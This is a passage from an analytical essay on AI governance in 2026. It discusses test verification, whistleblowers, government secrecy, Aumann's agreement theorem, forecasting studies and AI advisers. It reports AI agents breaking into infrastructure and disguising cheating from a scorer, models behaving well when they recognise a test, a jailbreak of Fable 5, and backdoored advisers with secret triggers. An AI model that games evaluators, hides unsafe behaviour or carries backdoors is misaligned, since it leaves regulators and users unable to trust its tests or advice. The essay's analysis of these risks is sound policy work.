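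METR has argued that a full investigation should also find the cause of such behaviour, for example by tracing it to particular training runs, and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A government deciding whether OpenAI could safely resume training would need those answers more than an account of what the agents wrote to each other. In August it had to rely on OpenAI's own statements for most of them.

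### Employees who speak up

One of a developer's main protections is that outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding bad test results or has no results to report. An employee who knows about an undisclosed test can remove that protection by telling officials that the results exist. Even the possibility of a leak may persuade managers to disclose first. Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models.

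Officials could also compare the company's account with an employee's. Wolitzky shows that a receiver with two informed senders can sometimes learn the whole truth by responding to any disagreement in a way that both dislike. A regulator might delay a model whenever the company and the employee contradicted each other about a test. But this would fail if the employee wanted the delay, because they could get it by raising a false alarm. Documents that officials can check are much better evidence than a contradiction.

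Some warnings from staff show what people at AI companies believe without revealing any hidden facts. CBS News reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His resignation makes it more likely that he was sincere, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether a particular model is dangerous.

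### When a model behaves differently in a test

A test result is useful only if the model behaves roughly the same way outside the test. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI reported after the July break-in that its model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. Tests in a research setting might therefore exaggerate the danger to ordinary customers, while tests in ChatGPT's settings could miss the danger inside OpenAI, where the break-in began.

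Models may also behave better because they recognise a test. OpenAI's agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and some worked on ways to make cheating look legitimate. This shows that a model can adapt its behaviour to what it thinks an examiner will see.

Suppose that one model in ten is unsafe, and that a test catches 90% of the unsafe ones and passes every safe one. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being unsafe. If half of the unsafe models that the test would have caught recognise it and behave well, that chance rises to almost 6%. A failure still proves that a model is unsafe, because safe models never fail. Better hiding therefore weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure, which makes it harder for a developer with a safe model to prove that it is safe.

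Testers can respond by making tests resemble real use, by studying models at work and by examining how models function internally. All three require deeper access than testers get by borrowing a finished model for a few weeks. The developer may be reluctant to give that access for reasons unrelated to safety, such as protecting its designs from competitors.

### When the government holds the secret

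Governments sometimes know more than developers, particularly about foreign spies and hackers. If officials want tighter security than a developer does at every level of threat, they are the ones who face the cheap-talk problem. The developer learns less from hearing that the threat is grave than from hearing that it is small, because officials would call a wider range of threats grave. If the evidence is classified and a company hears only warnings, it can't tell a serious danger from officials' ordinary caution.

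The June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 show that developers can check some of the government's claims but not others. The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The jailbreak has since been fixed, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Anthropic could try the jailbreak itself, so the two sides could agree that it existed even if they disagreed about how serious it was. Officials would find it much harder to prove that a foreign state planned to exploit it, because the proof might expose an informant or an intercepted message.

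RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* explains that a classified threshold also determines which models the government asks to see before release. A developer that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether officials apply it equally to its competitors. Secrecy also makes honest mistakes harder to correct. The Department of War eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after deployment, but Anthropic could dispute the claim only because it knew what the claim was.

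Governments can make their warnings easier to believe by showing the evidence to developers' employees who have security clearances. Anthropic already has such employees, although people in that position may be unable to explain the decision to their colleagues. Officials could also release old warnings that are no longer sensitive, so that developers could see how often those warnings had been right. In August 2026, five Democratic senators asked the administration who evaluates the risk of new models (*Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, Senator Warner's office, 2026). In the same letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they also asked about a role for independent experts. An expert with a clearance could compare the government's evidence with the developer's, but would depend on the government for that clearance, much as METR depended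 on OpenAI for its transcripts.

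## Whether shared reports, forecasts and AI advice produce agreement

Even if a government and a developer believe each other's evidence, they may draw different conclusions from it. A theorem in economics gives exact conditions under which people who tell each other their opinions must end up agreeing, but developers and officials rarely meet those conditions. In the best experiment so far, participants argued about AI risk for two months and hardly changed their minds.

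### When people cannot agree to disagree

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that two people with the same prior must give an event the same probability if the probabilities they give it are common knowledge. A prior is the probability someone gives an event before seeing any evidence. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

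The proof is short. Let *A* be the event and *P* the full set of situations that their common knowledge leaves open. If it is common knowledge that one person puts the chance of *A* at *q*₁, that person would give the same figure in every situation in *P*, so the average chance of *A* across *P* is *q*₁. By the same reasoning it is also *q*₂, the other person's figure. People with the same prior calculate the same average, so

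*q*₁ = *p*(*A* given *P*) = *q*₂

Two people can reach agreement even if they have seen different evidence. Aumann imagines two people who think every possible bias of a coin is equally likely. Each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

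Suppose instead that each makes four tosses, and that one gets three heads and the other gets one. They will again announce 2/3 and 1/3, as they did after a single toss. If neither knows how many tosses the other made, each may give more weight to their own results. Aumann's result implies that they will still agree eventually if they keep announcing revised figures, but they would agree sooner if they shared the evidence itself. If both knew that one person had got three heads in four tosses and the other had got tails on a single toss, both would immediately estimate 4/7. A developer and a regulator who exchange only their estimates of a model's danger have the same difficulty, because neither can tell from the other's estimate how much testing went into it.

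Real people may not share a prior. Aumann acknowledged that people who respect each other still disagree strongly about probabilities, which might count against the assumption that they do. He thought this evidence inconclusive, because each person may suspect the other of systematic bias, such as ignoring unpleasant information. A ministry and an AI company can easily suspect each other of such bias when the company has a model to sell and the ministry has an election to win.

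Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* identifies further assumptions hidden in the proof, such as that the two people have common knowledge of which prior they share and how each revises it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* adds that it can be hard to make honest estimates common knowledge. The theory of cheap talk shows that this is a serious obstacle when the person giving the estimate wants a particular decision.

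Even if every condition held, the theorem would produce agreement only about beliefs. In the simple model of delay, a firm and a government both put the chance of disaster at 1%, yet the firm wanted to release its AI model at once and the government wanted to wait 2.2 months.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, brought together 11 people who were sceptical that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were worried that it might (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting events. The worried participants were all experts in the subject, suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by members of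 the effective altruism community.

For eight weeks, sceptics and worried participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
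| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap narrowed by about a fifth, almost entirely because the worried participants became less worried. Many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. Both groups expected very capable AI, but they disagreed about how quickly it would transform the world and what kind of reasoning to trust. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried participants started from cases in which other species died out after a more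 intelligent one arrived, as many large mammals did after humans reached their continents.

The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The sceptics' best cruxes concerned lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking by AI, while the worried participants' best cruxes concerned alignment research. Tests designed to settle one side's doubts could therefore fail to change the other side's views.

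Both groups also expected their own views to shift depending on whether their peers changed their minds. If officials and company staff behave similarly, a shared report may persuade them mainly by first persuading colleagues they respect.

The study was small, and its participants' forecasts did not bind any company or government. It also took place three years before the break-ins of 2026, which were closer to the demonstrations the sceptics had asked for than anything available at the time. If the experiment were repeated now, participants might change their forecasts more.

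### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the risk

Two sides can learn from the same event, end up further apart in their beliefs and still come to support the same policy. The ministry's proposed testing law, for example, would cost $2 billion and might prevent a $500 billion accident. If nobody discounts the future, the law is worthwhile for anyone who counts all the harm and puts the chance of the accident above 0.4%.

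Suppose an official puts the chance at 20% and a developer at 0.1%. The official thinks a certain warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing, and would move to 30% if it appeared and 10% if it didn't. The developer gives the sign a 2% chance and would move to 3% if it appeared. If the sign appears, the gap between their estimates grows from about 20 percentage points to 27, but the developer's estimate is now well above the 0.4% threshold for supporting the law, so both support it. If the sign doesn't appear, the gap halves and they still disagree about the law. A study that measures only whether forecasts converge can therefore miss agreement about the law.

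### How beliefs moved in 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers 264 experts and superforecasters gave in summer 2025 with those they gave in April and May 2026. The panel rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

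| Mean expected impact | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters more than halved, while the gap between experts and the public grew. Nine months of news seem to have increased agreement among specialists more than eight weeks of argument did in 2023, though the questions were different and the panel had no comparison group. The averages also hide movement in both directions, with 15% of participants raising their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowering it by more than a point. Expecting a larger impact doesn't necessarily mean expecting more harm. In the spring survey, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive, compared with 42% of the public.

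The panel's next survey, between 19 May and 10 June, covered harm from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

Forecasters agreed that catastrophe is more likely if AI progresses quickly, which matters for whether to delay it. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Optimists and pessimists both explained that fast progress leaves society less time to adapt. Both therefore have some reason to value extra time, although this doesn't settle how much they should give up to get it.

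People who agree on the facts can still disagree about what they mean for policy. In a survey, the median expert and the median superforecaster each gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Respondents who expected a restriction soon took Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while those who expected one later argued that companies' own restraint made government action less necessary. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models, imposed two days after the survey closed, did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

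### What information does to legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment in which researchers emailed about 7,300 American state legislators in late 2021 on behalf of an AI think tank. Legislators were randomly assigned to receive expert information, a story or, in the control group, only a description of the organisation. The researchers measured engagement by recording who clicked on links or signed up for and attended a webinar. Compared with the control group, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, and the researchers judged the two about equally effective.

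*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one story about competition with China and another about the arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Ethical arguments interested legislators as much as economic ones did. Legislators were more likely to engage if their state had no AI laws, but also if their legislature was well staffed, so those with the fewest other sources of information did not necessarily use what they received.

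A click shows attention, which may not change beliefs, let alone votes. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, came closer to measuring support for policy by testing whether briefings changed legislators' positions. In an unnamed southern state, he briefed about 75 legislators, each on four bills chosen at random from a set of 16. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* presents his work as an optimistic account of lawmakers. But the bills were ordinary state business, and legislators may trust a briefing from a legislative caucus more than a report from a company that the bill would regulate.

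Trust in experts may also have weakened since those experiments. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff combined a survey of state legislators with case studies of AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They found that deference to nonpartisan experts had helped the parties compromise. Compromise became harder once lobbying grew more coordinated and AI became linked to existing partisan disputes. A shared report is therefore likely to have the most influence before the parties take sides.

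### Deliberation by the public

In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of people answer questions, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and then answer again. Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran one on AI chatbots in October 2023, with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Afterwards, most participants were willing to let chatbots behave like humans as long as users knew they were talking to a machine.

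Deliberative polling could help with long-term policy because, unlike an ordinary survey, it gives people time to consider costs as well as risks. Support for AI safety falls when a survey question mentions a pause, and a deliberative poll could show whether it falls further or recovers after discussion. The 2023 poll doesn't show this because it concerned the behaviour of a product already on sale. A company had also helped to choose the subject. A poll on delaying frontier models would be more useful if a government and several developers agreed on the questions and briefing material beforehand.

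### International scientific reports

The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing governments have to a shared reference on the risks of advanced AI. It began with the summit Britain hosted in 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominated advisers to comment on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the text. By contrast, governments approve the main summaries of the UN's climate reports line by line. Bengio's arrangement makes it harder for governments to remove an unwelcome finding, but easier for them to ignore the report, since they never approved its wording.

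The International AI Safety Report records disagreements among experts instead of averaging their views. According to its first edition, published in January 2025, some experts thought loss of control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. An official can learn from this that the science has not settled the question, but not how long to delay a model's release. The report makes no policy recommendations.

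Its influence on policy has been mostly indirect. The California report by Bommasani and colleagues cites it, and State Senator Scott Wiener drew on that report when he revised SB 53. Shared evidence therefore contributed to a law that OpenAI and Anthropic could both accept, though the law requires disclosure rather than delay.

The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than government representatives and must write annual reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over the objections of the United States. American officials who reject the panel are unlikely to treat its findings as a basis for agreement. The panel has also had little time to influence any policy. It may be more useful to governments without their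 own safety institutes.

### AI advisers that both sides could trust

Some legislators already take advice from AI. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026) describes Kent Roe, a part-time representative in South Dakota who increasingly relies on AI to manage his workload. The state's lawmakers share about 60 staff for research and drafting. Busy legislators like Roe may adopt AI advisers long before anyone has shown that their advice is sound.

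In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman argues that AI advisers with a proven record could bring much of society to agree on contested questions of fact. To establish that record, he suggests, developers can train a model only on material up to a certain date and then test it on later events. This works well for questions with many separate answers, such as what will happen to each of a million workers. It works less well for wars or recessions, because there is only one history to learn from, and correcting a model's forecast of one event can reveal the answers to others.

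The next step is to test honesty. A newspaper article can mislead readers without containing a false sentence, but researchers can measure whether reading it leaves people with more false beliefs about checkable facts. Shulman suggests testing AI advisers in a similar way. Researchers would choose a small set of rules for good reasoning, then train a model to deceive people while obeying those rules. If the model kept failing to deceive them, the rules would be strong enough to use on questions whose answers can't easily be checked.

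Each side also needs its own access to the AI models that give advice. Technical experts from rival parties or countries would use the same methods to train their own models or audit someone else's. If the resulting AI advisers gave the same answer, voters who didn't understand the technical work would still have a reason to believe it, much as people can trust a finding about dinosaurs that scientists of every religion accept.

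AI advice might change officials' incentives as well as their beliefs. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a politician who paid for a vaccine that failed risked embarrassment, while one who spent too little might escape blame. Shulman thinks a trusted public forecast would reverse these incentives, because voters would know that the politician had ignored good advice. Forecasts could also give politicians more reason to prepare for AI accidents, since voters otherwise seldom reward such preparation.

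The first step has seen the most progress. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) compares forecasters by their Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, behind superforecasters at 0.081. In a spring 2026 tournament, a bot built on Claude 4.5 Sonnet came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, but also 33rd among the 54 most active. More capable models have appeared since. However, a good record on questions that resolve within months is only weak evidence of skill at predicting a catastrophe decades away.

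### Objections to AI advisers

One objection to relying on AI advice is that developers build the advisers. Shulman admits that an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI may reasonably doubt an answer that favours OpenAI. An audit may not resolve that doubt, because a developer can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret signal, and nobody can yet reliably find such a backdoor. Letting each side train its own model would help, but a country or company that is far ahead may refuse to share the weights that give it bargaining power. Shulman considers these early situations the hardest, and they are also when a decision to delay could matter most.

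Agreement between advisers may also be weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, an answer they both give is right about 94% of the time. If they learned from the same material and always make the same mistakes, it is still right only 80% of the time. Republicans and Democrats could each audit a model and both miss an error that came from shared training data.

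Users may prefer flattery to accuracy. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, supports the idea of trusted advisers but worries that they might strengthen each person's existing beliefs. He also expects companies to advertise biased systems as truthful. Shulman notes that hardly anyone would choose a service that openly promised to lie, but many choose news that favours their own side. The public also doesn't expect much from AI advice so far. In the institute's spring survey, 39% of the public expected AI to make people worse at difficult decisions and 36.9% expected it to make them better. Among experts, 58.3% expected an improvement.

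Goldhaber hopes that if runaway AI development is dangerous, AI advisers all over the world will reach that conclusion and everyone will know that the others have heard it too. This would create the common knowledge that Aumann's theorem requires. He says nobody should design an adviser to recommend a halt, because people would stop trusting it. He also warns that developers might take longer to build trustworthy advisers than to build more capable models, so the advice could arrive too late.

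Better forecasts could also intensify a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms may lose their reason to pace themselves if they learn that the hazard is lower than they feared. When the hazard is in the middle range, the firms can know it exactly and still race. An adviser might tell a government that a short lead would soon bring a decisive military advantage. If both rivals believed this forecast, neither would want to slow down first. To help them, an adviser would have to show that an agreement was possible and that each side could check whether the other was keeping it.

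### Which disagreements evidence can remove

The hypothetical developer Larch had four possible reasons to oppose the ministry's testing law, and new evidence affects each one differently. In the table, the ministry still sees a 1% chance of a $500 billion accident in fifteen years, and all amounts are in billions of dollars. Larch supports the law when its value exceeds its cost.

| Why Larch opposes the law | Cost | Value now | Everyone accepts a 1% chance | The accident is five years away | Everyone accepts a 5% chance |
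|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It would pay for only a tenth of the damage | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| It thinks the chance is 0.1% | 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 25 |
| It discounts future losses by 15% a year | 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| A foreign rival would take its customers | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Shared evidence directly removes only the disagreement about how likely the accident is. Evidence about when the accident might happen can persuade the version of Larch that discounts the future, even if it remains just as impatient. But the version that would pay for only a tenth of the damage can accept everything in the ministry's report and still oppose the law. For the version with a foreign rival, evidence helps mainly by persuading the rival to accept the same limit or by showing that the rival has complied.

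Strong enough evidence can overcome all four objections, as the last column shows, because the danger becomes large compared with everything else. Strong evidence can also favour the developer. If everyone accepted that the chance was 0.1%, the testing would be worth only $0.5 billion even to the ministry, which should then drop its law.
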